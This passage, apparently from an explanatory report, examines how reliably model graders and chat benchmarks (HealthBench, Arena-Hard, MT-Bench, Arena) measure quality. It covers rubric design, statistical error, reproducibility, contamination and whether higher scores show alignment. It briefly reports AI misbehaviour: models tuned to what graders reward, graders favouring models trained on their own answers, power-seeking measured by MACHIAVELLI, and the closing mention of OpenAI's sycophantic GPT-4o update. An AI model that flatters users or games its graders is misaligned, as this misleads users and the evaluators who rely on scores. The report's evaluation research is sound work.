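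BiGGen Bench had model graders score the same responses with MT-Bench's general criteria, FLASK's criteria, and its own. Its own criteria matched human scores most closely. A smaller open grader using them agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 Turbo did using the general criteria. FLASK's criteria did worse than the general ones, which contradicts Ye and colleagues' result. The researchers suspect this is because FLASK's makers chose the skills first and then matched them to prompts, whereas BiGGen Bench's makers wrote the prompts first. More detailed criteria may therefore help only when they suit the prompt. The comparison also favored BiGGen Bench's criteria, because the same team wrote them and the prompts.

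Some parts of a breakdown are more reliable than others. GPT-4 Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with people's scores on grounding (keeping to the material and instructions supplied), but only 0.48 on theory of mind (working out what other people think and feel). A two-point gap in theory of mind is therefore weaker evidence than the same gap in grounding.

### Expert rubrics: HealthBench

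OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses rubrics written by experts. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and it consists of 5,000 conversations about health. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the number of criteria at 48,000, or nearly ten per conversation. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points. A model grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score for a conversation is

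score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a user says their father has chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for using plain language, and subtracts 8 for advising the user to wait until morning. A plainly written response that asks about symptoms but advises waiting scores (6 + 4 − 8)/20, or 0.10. If it doesn't ask about symptoms, it scores (4 − 8)/20, or −0.20.

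Papers differ on how HealthBench scoring handles negative results. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) allows a single conversation to score below zero, while *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises every negative score to zero. For two conversations with scores of 0.80 and −0.20, the average is 0.30 under the first rule and 0.40 under the second. Under the second rule, a harmful response also scores no lower than a useless one. Anyone comparing HealthBench scores from different teams should check which rule each team used.

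To test the grader, OpenAI compared its decisions with those of physicians. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a test set of 29,511 response-criterion pairs with 60,896 physician labels, about two per pair. The measure is macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) defines as the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the criteria that a response meets and one for finding those it doesn't. A grader that always answers "met" scores badly on macro-F1, as it would on balanced accuracy.

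The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1, the original grader, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. But the test set covers only 34 criteria, all of which physicians had agreed on, so this agreement is weak evidence of how well the grader applies the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for particular conversations.

HealthBench's results also show that averages are a poor guide to safety. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the best models' average score doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower than their average. They also remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for missing information.

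HealthBench is now less useful for comparing leading models. *InclusionMed*'s researchers ran it on eight models in 2026 and left it out of their index because it did little to separate them. They used HealthBench Professional instead, in which models respond to 525 conversations with clinicians. Physicians wrote a rubric for each case, and the scoring includes an adjustment for the length of the response. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the scores from its launch:

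| Source of the responses | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Newer models have replaced most of these. OpenAI made both the benchmark and the clinical product that ranks first, so the 11-point gap between GPT-5.4 with and without that product needs an independent check.

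### Whether the finer scores carry separate information

Five scores are more informative than one only if they can differ. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues tested this on Arena-Hard in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025). They had four model graders compare pairs of responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93. At that level, the ranking on one criterion predicts about 86% of the variation in the ranking on another, so the five scores provide little more information than one.

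They then tested whether the five scores explained the overall verdict, using the regression

overall verdict = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + error

where each f is the score on one criterion and each β is the weight that the grader seems to give it. They also tried a more flexible version with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever fitted better. The table gives the share of the variation in the verdicts that remained unexplained.

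| Grader | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

If the verdict followed from the criteria, these figures would be close to zero. A developer who looked at DeepSeek's five scores to find out why a model had lost would learn almost nothing.

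Feuer and colleagues conclude that many graders don't apply the rubric they receive, but their results don't prove this for every benchmark. They added the five separate scores themselves, since Arena-Hard's usual grader gives only a verdict, and all four graders are now old. Some of the unexplained variation is probably chance, as the rerun of GPT-4.1 suggests. Some of the correlation may also be real, because a stronger model tends to be both more correct and more complete. A better test would put a factual error into a well-written response and check whether only the correctness score fell.

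When Feuer and colleagues repeated the regression on Arena-Hard's final rankings, the criteria explained nearly all of the variation. They argue that the conversion to rankings hides the graders' inconsistency. But averaging over hundreds of prompts also removes random error, so the fit would be much better at that stage even for a sound benchmark. The averaging can't show whether the grader was responding to correctness or to style.

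*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier analysis, found more separation between the criteria. It used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many scores, on 12,000 Arena-Hard judgements by GPT-4o. Correctness, completeness and style were all closely tied to a single hidden variable, with loadings (a measure of the strength of the tie) of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. Safety and conciseness had loadings of only 0.10 and −0.10. GPT-4o's conciseness score therefore added information, but its correctness score was hard to tell apart from its style score. That is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether a response is true.

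Defenders of fine-grained scoring reply that the problem is broad criteria scored on a sliding scale. A grader that rates a response highly overall can easily raise its mark for "completeness". There is less room to do this with a yes-or-no question such as "Does the response tell the user to call an ambulance?" HealthBench also calculates its overall score directly from such answers, so the criteria account for the whole score. In WildBench, by contrast, the checklist only guides the grader's verdict.

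Some evidence supports this reply. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced broad principles for judging health assistants with yes-or-no criteria, and the grader's agreement with a panel of six experts rose from a kappa of 0.431 to 0.787. Ye and colleagues padded responses with extra words and found that a grader was more likely to keep its score unchanged if its criteria were more specific. Both results suggest that specific questions make graders more accurate, but they don't directly show that the answers are independent of one another. A grader could still answer "yes" too readily throughout a response it favors. This is harder to test when each criterion belongs to one prompt, because each tested model then provides only one data point per criterion.

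### The statistical cost of subdividing

Even perfectly accurate graders can't prevent small categories from having large errors. The error of an average over n prompts is proportional to 1/√n. If an evaluator divides n prompts equally into k categories, each category has n/k prompts, and its error is proportional to

1/√(n/k) = √k × 1/√n

If responses vary about as much within each category as they do overall, the error for each of k categories is about √k times the overall error, or about 4.5 times with 20 categories.

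More categories also mean more chances of a false finding. If an evaluator tests each of k categories at the usual 5% level and the new version is no different in any of them, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, provided that the tests are independent. The table shows both effects for the test with 2,000 prompts, at a pass rate of 70%. The margins of error are for the difference between two versions, treating their results as independent. (They are usually smaller when both versions answer the same prompts.)

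| Categories | Prompts in each | Margin of error (95%) | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2.8 points | 5% |
| 4 | 500 | 5.7 points | 19% |
| 10 | 200 | 9.0 points | 40% |
| 20 | 100 | 12.7 points | 64% |
| 50 | 40 | 20.1 points | 92% |

The new version's gain of 4 points overall is clearly larger than the margin of 2.8. Its loss of 15 points on medicine questions is only just larger than the margin for 100 prompts. That loss is fairly good evidence of a real problem if the team had planned to check medicine, but much weaker evidence if the team found it by looking through 20 categories for the worst result, because on average one category in 20 will reach significance at the 5% level by chance.

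The Bonferroni correction, which Feuer and colleagues used when testing their correlations, reduces false findings by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 categories, a difference has to reach about 20 points to be significant, so the 15-point loss would not qualify. But if the new version really were 15 points worse on medicine questions, a test with 100 prompts and the corrected threshold would miss the difference about three times in four.

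Labelling each prompt with several skills makes each skill's score more precise. In FLASK, each prompt counts towards three of the twelve skills, so an average skill has 435 prompts instead of 145, and the error in its score is about twice that of the overall score instead of 3.5 times. However, the skill scores then share many responses, so one bad response can lower three scores at once. BiGGen Bench has about 85 prompts per capability, enough to find large differences, but only about ten per task, too few to tell much about a model's ability at any one task.

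The team would need 40,000 prompts to make each of the 20 category scores as precise as the overall score. It would need far fewer if it used the breakdown to find suspicious results and then tested only those again. With 300 new medicine questions, the margin of error would be about 7 points. A second loss of 15 points could hardly be chance, and the team would not have to correct for the other 19 categories, because it had chosen medicine before seeing the new results.

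## Whether a result can be repeated

A team that retests a suspicious result, such as a new model version doing worse on medicine questions, needs to know how much the score varies between identical runs, because language models don't always respond the same way twice. Another team may be unable to reproduce the run without the same grader or settings. Even if anyone can repeat a run exactly, new prompts or new voters may change how the models rank.

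### Running the same test twice

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the software instead always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, an evaluator can fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that the random picks are the same on every run.

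Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different responses to the same prompt, because computers round their results. Suppose a computer that keeps three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each sum of 100.4 rounds back to 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can decide which one the software picks, and the rest of the response depends on that token.

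The order of the arithmetic changes because servers process requests in batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the arithmetic can be perfectly repeatable at one batch size and still give a different result at another. The response to a test prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab calls this varying load the main cause of the problem. Fixing the seed doesn't help, since it controls only the random picks.

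According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), rounding has a negligible effect on tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and a large effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The effect on scores can be serious. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites research in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Evaluators who run an open model on their own machines can use slower software that gives the same result however requests are batched. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version. Users of a hosted model usually don't have this option.

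A model grader adds its own variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), graders compared the same pairs of responses repeatedly, and their verdicts had an average flip rate of 13.6%. The rate was above 20% on 28% of the questions. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured how well graders agreed with themselves on MT-Bench, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Llama 3.1 reached 0.265 and DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.507. Researchers usually want at least 0.8.

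Many of these reversals cancel out in an average, as they did when GPT-4.1 regraded Arena-Hard. If each of 500 verdicts had a 10% chance of flipping, the win rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. With 80 verdicts, it would be 3.4 points. Even 1.3 points matters when models are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its grading ten times on 200 responses per task. The uncertainty from the grader alone was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models, so its makers advise readers to treat the ranking as a set of broad tiers.

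Lowering the temperature reduces variation between runs, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing so for the tested model because it can change the average score. A model might answer one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. If its success rates on a whole set of such questions were spread evenly between 33% and 100%, its average would rise from 67% to 75%, although the model had not changed. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results.

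Lowering the grader's temperature seems safer. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that a temperature of 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated grades. Lowering it to zero changed each of the 11 graders' average scores by at most 9 points out of 1,000. But Tiwari's experiment with two small graders showed that a more consistent grader isn't necessarily more accurate.

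### What another team needs

To rebuild a run, another team needs to know:

- the prompts, including any subset that the evaluator selected
- the template and system prompt that surround them
- the exact version of the tested model
- its temperature, maximum length and reasoning effort (how much it may work through a problem before it answers)
- the grader's version, instructions and settings, and the order in which it saw the responses
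- the code that turns the verdicts into a score

Evaluators easily lose track of which model version they tested. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested a grader under the name "jev-latest" and didn't log which version answered in its main runs. The version could only be inferred from a separate test on the same day, which recorded version 1.13.0 for all 2,250 requests. A test run a month later might have recorded a different version.

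Length limits can matter just as much. When Lushtaku and colleagues compared open models, Qwen3.5-9B used up its 32,768 reasoning tokens on 10.7% of the prompts. EuroLLM-1.7B, which can handle much less text, reached its output limit on 24.1%. A team that set different limits would get different responses to many of these prompts and might mistakenly attribute the change in score to the models.

JudgeArena, a program by Lushtaku and colleagues, saves the full command, every setting and the software versions with each run. It also stores hashes of the grader's instructions and the selection of prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if even one character of the text changes.

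JudgeArena doesn't reproduce the scores on the official leaderboards. It keeps the original prompts, but its grader gives each response a score from 0 to 10, and the program converts the difference d into a probability of winning:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3d))

A two-point lead gives a 65% chance. The original Arena-Hard grader instead chooses one of five verdicts. Lushtaku and colleagues also expect scores to differ between versions of their program, so a team comparing a new model with older ones has to rerun them all.

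The researchers describe their runs as "fully reproducible", but they concede that they can't control rounding on graphics processors or changes to hosted models. They ran their main grader, Gemma 4 31B, through a hosted service even though it is an open model. Their paper also gives Olmo-3-7B-Think an average rank of 2.222 in the text and 2.111 in the table. The saved records should at least let someone find the source of such a difference.

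### When a provider withdraws a grader

Even a complete record is of limited use if the grader no longer exists, because nobody can check the old scores or add a new model to the same ranking. The original graders of MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are OpenAI models that nobody can download. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that silent updates and withdrawals can make such benchmarks impossible to repeat. They give the example of GPT-4o, whose retirement OpenAI has announced. GPT-4o was the original grader of m-Arena-Hard, the multilingual version of Arena-Hard.

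Replacing the grader can change the order of the models as well as their scores. This happened when Li and colleagues switched Arena-Hard's grader from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude 3 Opus. An evaluator who has kept the old responses can rescore them all with the new grader, which gives a consistent ranking even if some of the tested models are no longer available. If the provider announces the old grader's withdrawal in advance, the evaluator can score the same responses with both graders while both are available, and then see how much of any later change comes from the grader. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses this design to compare four successive releases of one model, from MiniMax-M2 to M2.7.

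An open grader avoids the problem because a provider can't withdraw files people have already downloaded. It can also grade as well as a closed one. In Lushtaku and colleagues' test on Arena battles, Gemma 4 31B agreed with voters about as well as Gemini 3.1 Flash (a kappa of 0.17 for each) and cost about half as much.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a team could repeat its run perfectly. The score would still depend on which prompts the benchmark happened to contain. Miller treats them as a random sample from all the prompts that its makers could have chosen. If a model wins a share p of n independent comparisons, the standard error is

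SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At a win rate of 50%, the numerator is 0.25, which gives these margins:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 | 5.6 points | ±11.0 points |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| WildBench | 1,024 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points |

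The formula counts every prompt as one win or one loss. If a grader gives ties or probabilities, the results vary less, so the margins of error are somewhat smaller.

Lushtaku and colleagues tested Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, with and without reasoning. On AlpacaEval, the reasoning version scored 54% and the ordinary one 44%, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. On MT-Bench, the scores were 71% and 63%, but the intervals overlapped (65% to 78% and 56% to 70%), so the gap was much weaker evidence of a difference.

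A developer can calculate before a test how many prompts it needs. If the two models answer separate sets of prompts, Miller's formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of A + variance of B) / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of size δ. For models that each pass about half of their prompts, both variances are 0.25. A difference of 3 points then requires 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0009, or about 4,360 independent prompts per model. None of the benchmarks in the table has even a quarter of that number.

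### Paired comparisons and related prompts

Giving both models the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because some prompts are hard for every model and affect both scores alike. Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 prompts:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 240 | 60 |
| A fails | 35 | 165 |

Model A passes 60% of the prompts and model B passes 55%. Because the models differ on only 95 prompts, the margin of error calculated from the difference on each prompt is 3.8 points, so A's 5-point lead is statistically significant. If the team had treated the two scores as independent, the margin would have been 6.1 points, and the lead would have seemed easily explained by chance.

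The saving depends on the correlation r between the two models' results:

SE(A − B)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

If both models answer the same prompts and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the number of prompts needed to detect a 3-point difference falls from 4,360 per model to 2,180. Miller's own example needs only 969 for the same difference, but it assumes that each prompt yields a fractional score with no random variation, and most chat graders give noisy verdicts.

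Asking for several responses to each prompt reduces that noise, but only up to a point. The variance of the average score is

(V + W/K) / n

where V is the variation between prompts, W is the average random variation on a single prompt, and K is the number of responses to each. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. For 500 prompts, four responses each reduce the margin from 4.4 to 3.1 points, and no number of repeats can bring it below 2.5. One response to each of 1,000 prompts also gives a margin of 3.1 with half as many responses, so new prompts are the better use of money if they are cheap to write.

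Related prompts make a result less precise than it looks. m-Arena-Hard translates the same 500 prompts into 23 languages, which makes 11,500 in all. If these were independent, the margin at a 50% win rate would be 0.9 points. If a model always did equally well on every translation of a prompt, there would be only 500 independent results, and the margin would be 4.4. Miller's clustered standard error handles cases in between by adding a term to the ordinary one:

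SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every pair of different prompts from the same group, counted in both orders. If related prompts tend to score above or below the average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. In Miller's tests with Anthropic's models, the error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage.

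The same problem affects verdicts. Arena-Hard's 1,000 verdicts per model come from 500 prompts, so they contain less information than verdicts on 1,000 separate prompts would. On Arena, one visitor may vote many times.

### Two votes that changed Arena's leader

Even on a leaderboard with tens of thousands of votes and small margins of error, first place can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models in the Bradley-Terry ranking, then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking to confirm the change. In a public set of older Arena votes, removing 2 of the 57,477 votes made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap places.

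| Data | Graders | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two deciding votes, visitors had preferred far weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, to versions of GPT-4. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 assess the responses, it predicted that a typical user would have chosen GPT-4's. Tamara Broderick, the senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention.

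The result is good evidence that the two leaders were practically tied, so a buyer had no reason to prefer the first to the second. When Huang and colleagues left out every battle involving the second-placed model, it took 38 removals to change the leader instead of 2. It also took more removals, 29, to change which models were first in Arena's official ranking, where models can share first place.

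Huang and colleagues removed votes they knew would affect the ranking, and chance would rarely remove exactly those votes. When they instead removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials; when they removed 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97. The study doesn't show that Arena's ranking is arbitrary, that anyone manipulated the votes, or that the middle and bottom of the table are in the wrong order.

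Rankings based on human and model grading were about equally fragile. Changing the leader took fewer removals of human votes than of model verdicts on Arena, but the reverse was true on MT-Bench. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking was more stable than Arena's because of its carefully written questions and expert graders. A simpler explanation is that the MT-Bench data covered only six models, with a clearer gap between the first two. MT-Bench separated few pairs of models in Li and colleagues' test of 20, so its stable first place here doesn't mean it is a more precise benchmark.

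### Public prompts leak and private ones are hard to check

The easiest way to make a benchmark repeatable is to publish its prompts, but published prompts can end up in training data. This contamination raises a model's score without making it better at new requests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that MMLU and the mathematics test MATH include questions from practice exams and contests that were already online. It also cites studies in which models did much worse on slightly altered GSM8K problems.

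Developers can tune a model to a chat benchmark's prompts and to what its grader rewards, even though these benchmarks often have no answer key to memorise. Singh and colleagues roughly doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard by training it on Arena data. Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge that all of JudgeArena's fixed benchmarks could be contaminated. They suggest that ComparIA, a French government site that keeps collecting new prompts and votes, could provide newer tests.

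An evaluator can keep the prompts secret, as MLCommons does with AILuminate's official test. Outsiders then have to trust the evaluator's choice of prompts and graders. Bansal and Maini are particularly concerned about companies such as Scale AI, which sell training data to the developers whose models they rank. Even if such a company never leaks a prompt, its graders may prefer responses that resemble the ones they wrote for a client.

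Researchers tested whether graders favour models trained on their own answers, using language models in place of human staff. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then both compared the two trained models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, and Claude preferred the one trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time. On Arena's scale, the model trained on GPT-4o's answers led by 7 points when GPT-4o graded and trailed by 81 when Claude did. At least one grader must have favoured the model trained on its own answers, but the experiment can't determine which. Human annotators may also have less uniform tastes than a single language model.

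Even a secret test set can leak, because testing a hosted model requires sending the prompts to its developer's servers, where the developer could store them. Evaluators can compare a model's scores on a public set and a hidden set of the same difficulty. A much higher public score would suggest contamination. AILuminate's practice and official sets are both large enough to detect a 3-point difference.

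Two other remedies let outsiders see more of the questions. With rotation, which LiveBench uses, evaluators regularly replace the questions. With delayed release, they keep a question set secret while it is in use and publish it afterwards.

| | Hidden test set | Rotation | Delayed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against leaks | lasts until someone copies or stores the prompts | depends on replacing prompts before developers train on them | lasts until publication, unless someone stores the prompts |
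| What outsiders can check | only what the owner discloses | any set that is public | past results, but not the current ones |
| Comparison over time | direct, if the prompts and grader stay the same | requires retesting old models or keeping some prompts | requires the same once a new set replaces the old |

A hidden set is best for tracking one risk over several years, provided people trust its owner. Rotation suits fast-moving comparisons of new models, where last year's scores matter less. Delayed release is a good compromise for a public ranking, because others can later examine the prompts, which discourages the evaluator from favouring a client. The evaluator could also publish a hash of the secret set before testing, as JudgeArena does for its grader's instructions, so that anyone could later confirm that the released prompts were the ones in the test. Outsiders would still need the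 saved responses and a working copy of the grader to repeat the scores.

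## Whether higher scores show progress in alignment

Papers on new training methods often treat a better chat score as proof of better alignment. *Style Outweighs Substance* cites several pre-2025 papers that relied mainly on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench or Arena-Hard and claimed in their abstracts to have reduced harm, improved reasoning or made responses more accurate. None of these benchmarks measures harm or accuracy separately. The claims therefore depend on the assumption that a model whose responses a grader prefers is also safer and more truthful.

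### Why users' approval counts for something

It is reasonable to assume that higher scores show progress in alignment, because doing what the user asked is part of alignment. Voters can see when a model has not behaved as intended, such as when it ignores a word limit or rewrites a file when the user only wanted an explanation. When Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on conversations, its knowledge score hardly changed but its MT-Bench score more than doubled. The model had become much better at responding to requests, which a knowledge test alone would not have shown.

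*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes and then criticises a related argument, which separates capability from "aimability", or how well people can direct a model towards a particular goal. According to this argument, a very capable model that misreads its instructions could do a great deal of damage, so better instruction following would be progress even if the model learned nothing new.

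This defence works best when users know what they want and can tell whether they got it. It works less well for a medical question, where the user may not notice a false answer. Ren and colleagues add that people sometimes want things they will regret the next day, or things that hurt others. Chat benchmarks mostly contain everyday tasks such as writing code and editing text, so a high score may show only that a model does such tasks well.

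### Preference scores and direct measures

*Style Outweighs Substance* compares Arena-Hard with direct measures from SOS-Bench, a suite of 19 existing benchmarks with known answers and 152,380 test items in total. SOS-Bench uses world knowledge as a measure of honesty, instruction following as a measure of helpfulness, and safety tests as a measure of harmlessness. In the paper, one model counts as better aligned than another if it does better on all three.

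Three small models that had already learned from example responses were each trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO). This method makes a model more likely to produce the kind of response graders preferred and less likely to produce the kind they rejected. The table gives the scores before and after DPO. The first column names the dataset of example responses.

| Starting dataset | Arena-Hard | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
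|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

DPO raised Arena-Hard scores and lowered knowledge scores for all three models. Instruction-following scores all changed by less than their margin of error, about 3.5 points each. By the researchers' definition, DPO made none of the models better aligned. Safety did improve, by five points for the Magpie model, so a developer who took that model's higher Arena-Hard score as a sign that it was safer and knew more would have been right only about safety.

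Another experiment shows what the grader responded to. The researchers took the Magpie model's responses after DPO and created several versions, each worse in one way. For one version, they changed an important fact in each response themselves, for instance by claiming that something never happened when it always did. They had GPT-4o-mini write the other versions, which were bland, very short or sarcastic, and told it to leave the facts alone. GPT-4o-mini then graded each version on Arena-Hard.

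| Change to every response | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A sarcastic model would annoy people, but it is hard to argue that its tone is seven times as bad as a serious error in every response. Still, the result doesn't prove that the grader gave more weight to tone than to accuracy. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and it may have missed some of the errors, which are harder to detect than sarcasm because they require knowledge of the subject. A stronger grader, or one with reference answers, might have penalised the errors more. The shorter responses may also have lost useful explanation along with the padding.

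The study's comparison of whole leaderboards is weaker evidence. Across eight leading models, HELM and LiveBench, the two suites with checkable answers, had a correlation of 0.94, and the two preference rankings, Arena-Hard and Arena, had one of 0.81. Correlations between a suite and a preference ranking were lower, from 0.40 for HELM and Arena-Hard to 0.68 for HELM and Arena. With only eight models, the usual 95% confidence interval for 0.40 runs from −0.42 to 0.86, and the one for 0.81 runs from 0.25 to 0.96. The abstract's claim that model graders' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures is stronger than these figures support.

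The choice of direct measures is also open to criticism, because a knowledge test is a poor measure of honesty. A model can score well on the test and still lie, or score badly and admit what it doesn't know. The researchers accept that honesty involves more than knowledge, and that people may not agree on a single standard for which model is better aligned. They also warn against applying their findings to every benchmark with a model grader, because they tested only Arena-Hard. The DPO results come from small models and one set of preference data, but they show that a method can more than double a chat score while making a model less knowledgeable. A paper that claims both kinds of improvement therefore needs to test for each.

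### How much of a chat score is capability

A chat score can also rise simply because the model is more capable. Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting such an improvement as progress in safety. To find out which benchmarks are open to this, they compared models' safety scores with a general capability score, which they built in four steps:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K.
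2. They rescaled each test to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weights that spread the models' weighted totals out as far as possible. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give a larger spread.)
4. They used these weights to calculate a single total for each model.

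The formula for model i is

capability score_i = w₁z_i1 + w₂z_i2 + … + w₁₂z_i12

where each z is the model's rescaled result on one test and each w is that test's weight. With only two positively correlated tests, both weights would be 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on the first and half a standard deviation above on the second would score 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.5, or about 1.06. In the real data, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results on the 12 tests.

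The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety or alignment benchmark. It was 0.787 for MT-Bench and 0.621 for Arena. The correlations with training compute were almost the same, at 0.798 and 0.615. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and the researchers call anything below 0.40 low. They conclude that a company can improve its scores on these alignment benchmarks just by training a larger model on more data.

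The comparison with 0.675 overstates how closely Arena tracks capability. If the capability score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests, a typical test has a correlation of about 0.84 with it (the square root of 0.708). MT-Bench comes close to that, but Arena falls well short. Squaring the rank correlations suggests that capability accounts for about 62% of the variation in models' rankings on MT-Bench and 39% on Arena. Much of the variation on Arena must therefore come from something else, such as style, instruction following or chance.

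The two studies seem to contradict each other, because one finds chat scores too loosely connected to knowledge tests and the other finds them too closely connected to capability. The choice of models explains at least part of the difference. Ren and colleagues included very weak models as well as strong ones, and almost any grader prefers a strong model to one that can barely answer. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared eight leading models, which differed less in capability, so style could have more influence on their ranking.

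A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. A patient who gets fewer false answers benefits even if the model improved only because it knows more. The reason for the improvement may not matter to someone choosing a model today, but it does matter to a company that wants credit for a new alignment method, because a larger model might have improved by the same amount without the method.

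Ren and colleagues want researchers to look for improvement beyond what greater capability would bring. Suppose that, among earlier models, each additional point of capability went with 4 more points on an honesty test. A new model is 2 points more capable, so its honesty score should be about 8 points higher. If the score is 11 points higher, the alignment method may explain the remaining 3. If it is only 8 points higher, the test provides no evidence that the method helped.

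Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not guarantee quality either. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero. Negative correlations are more informative. MACHIAVELLI, which tests for harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventure games, had a negative correlation. Stronger models tended to behave worse on it, so a developer could not improve the score just by building a more capable model. TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, had a strong positive correlation, probably because a model has to know the facts to reject a misconception.

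### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Both studies compare scores with other scores. In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether good scores were enough to release a model to ChatGPT's users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains in unusual detail why the company made the wrong decision.

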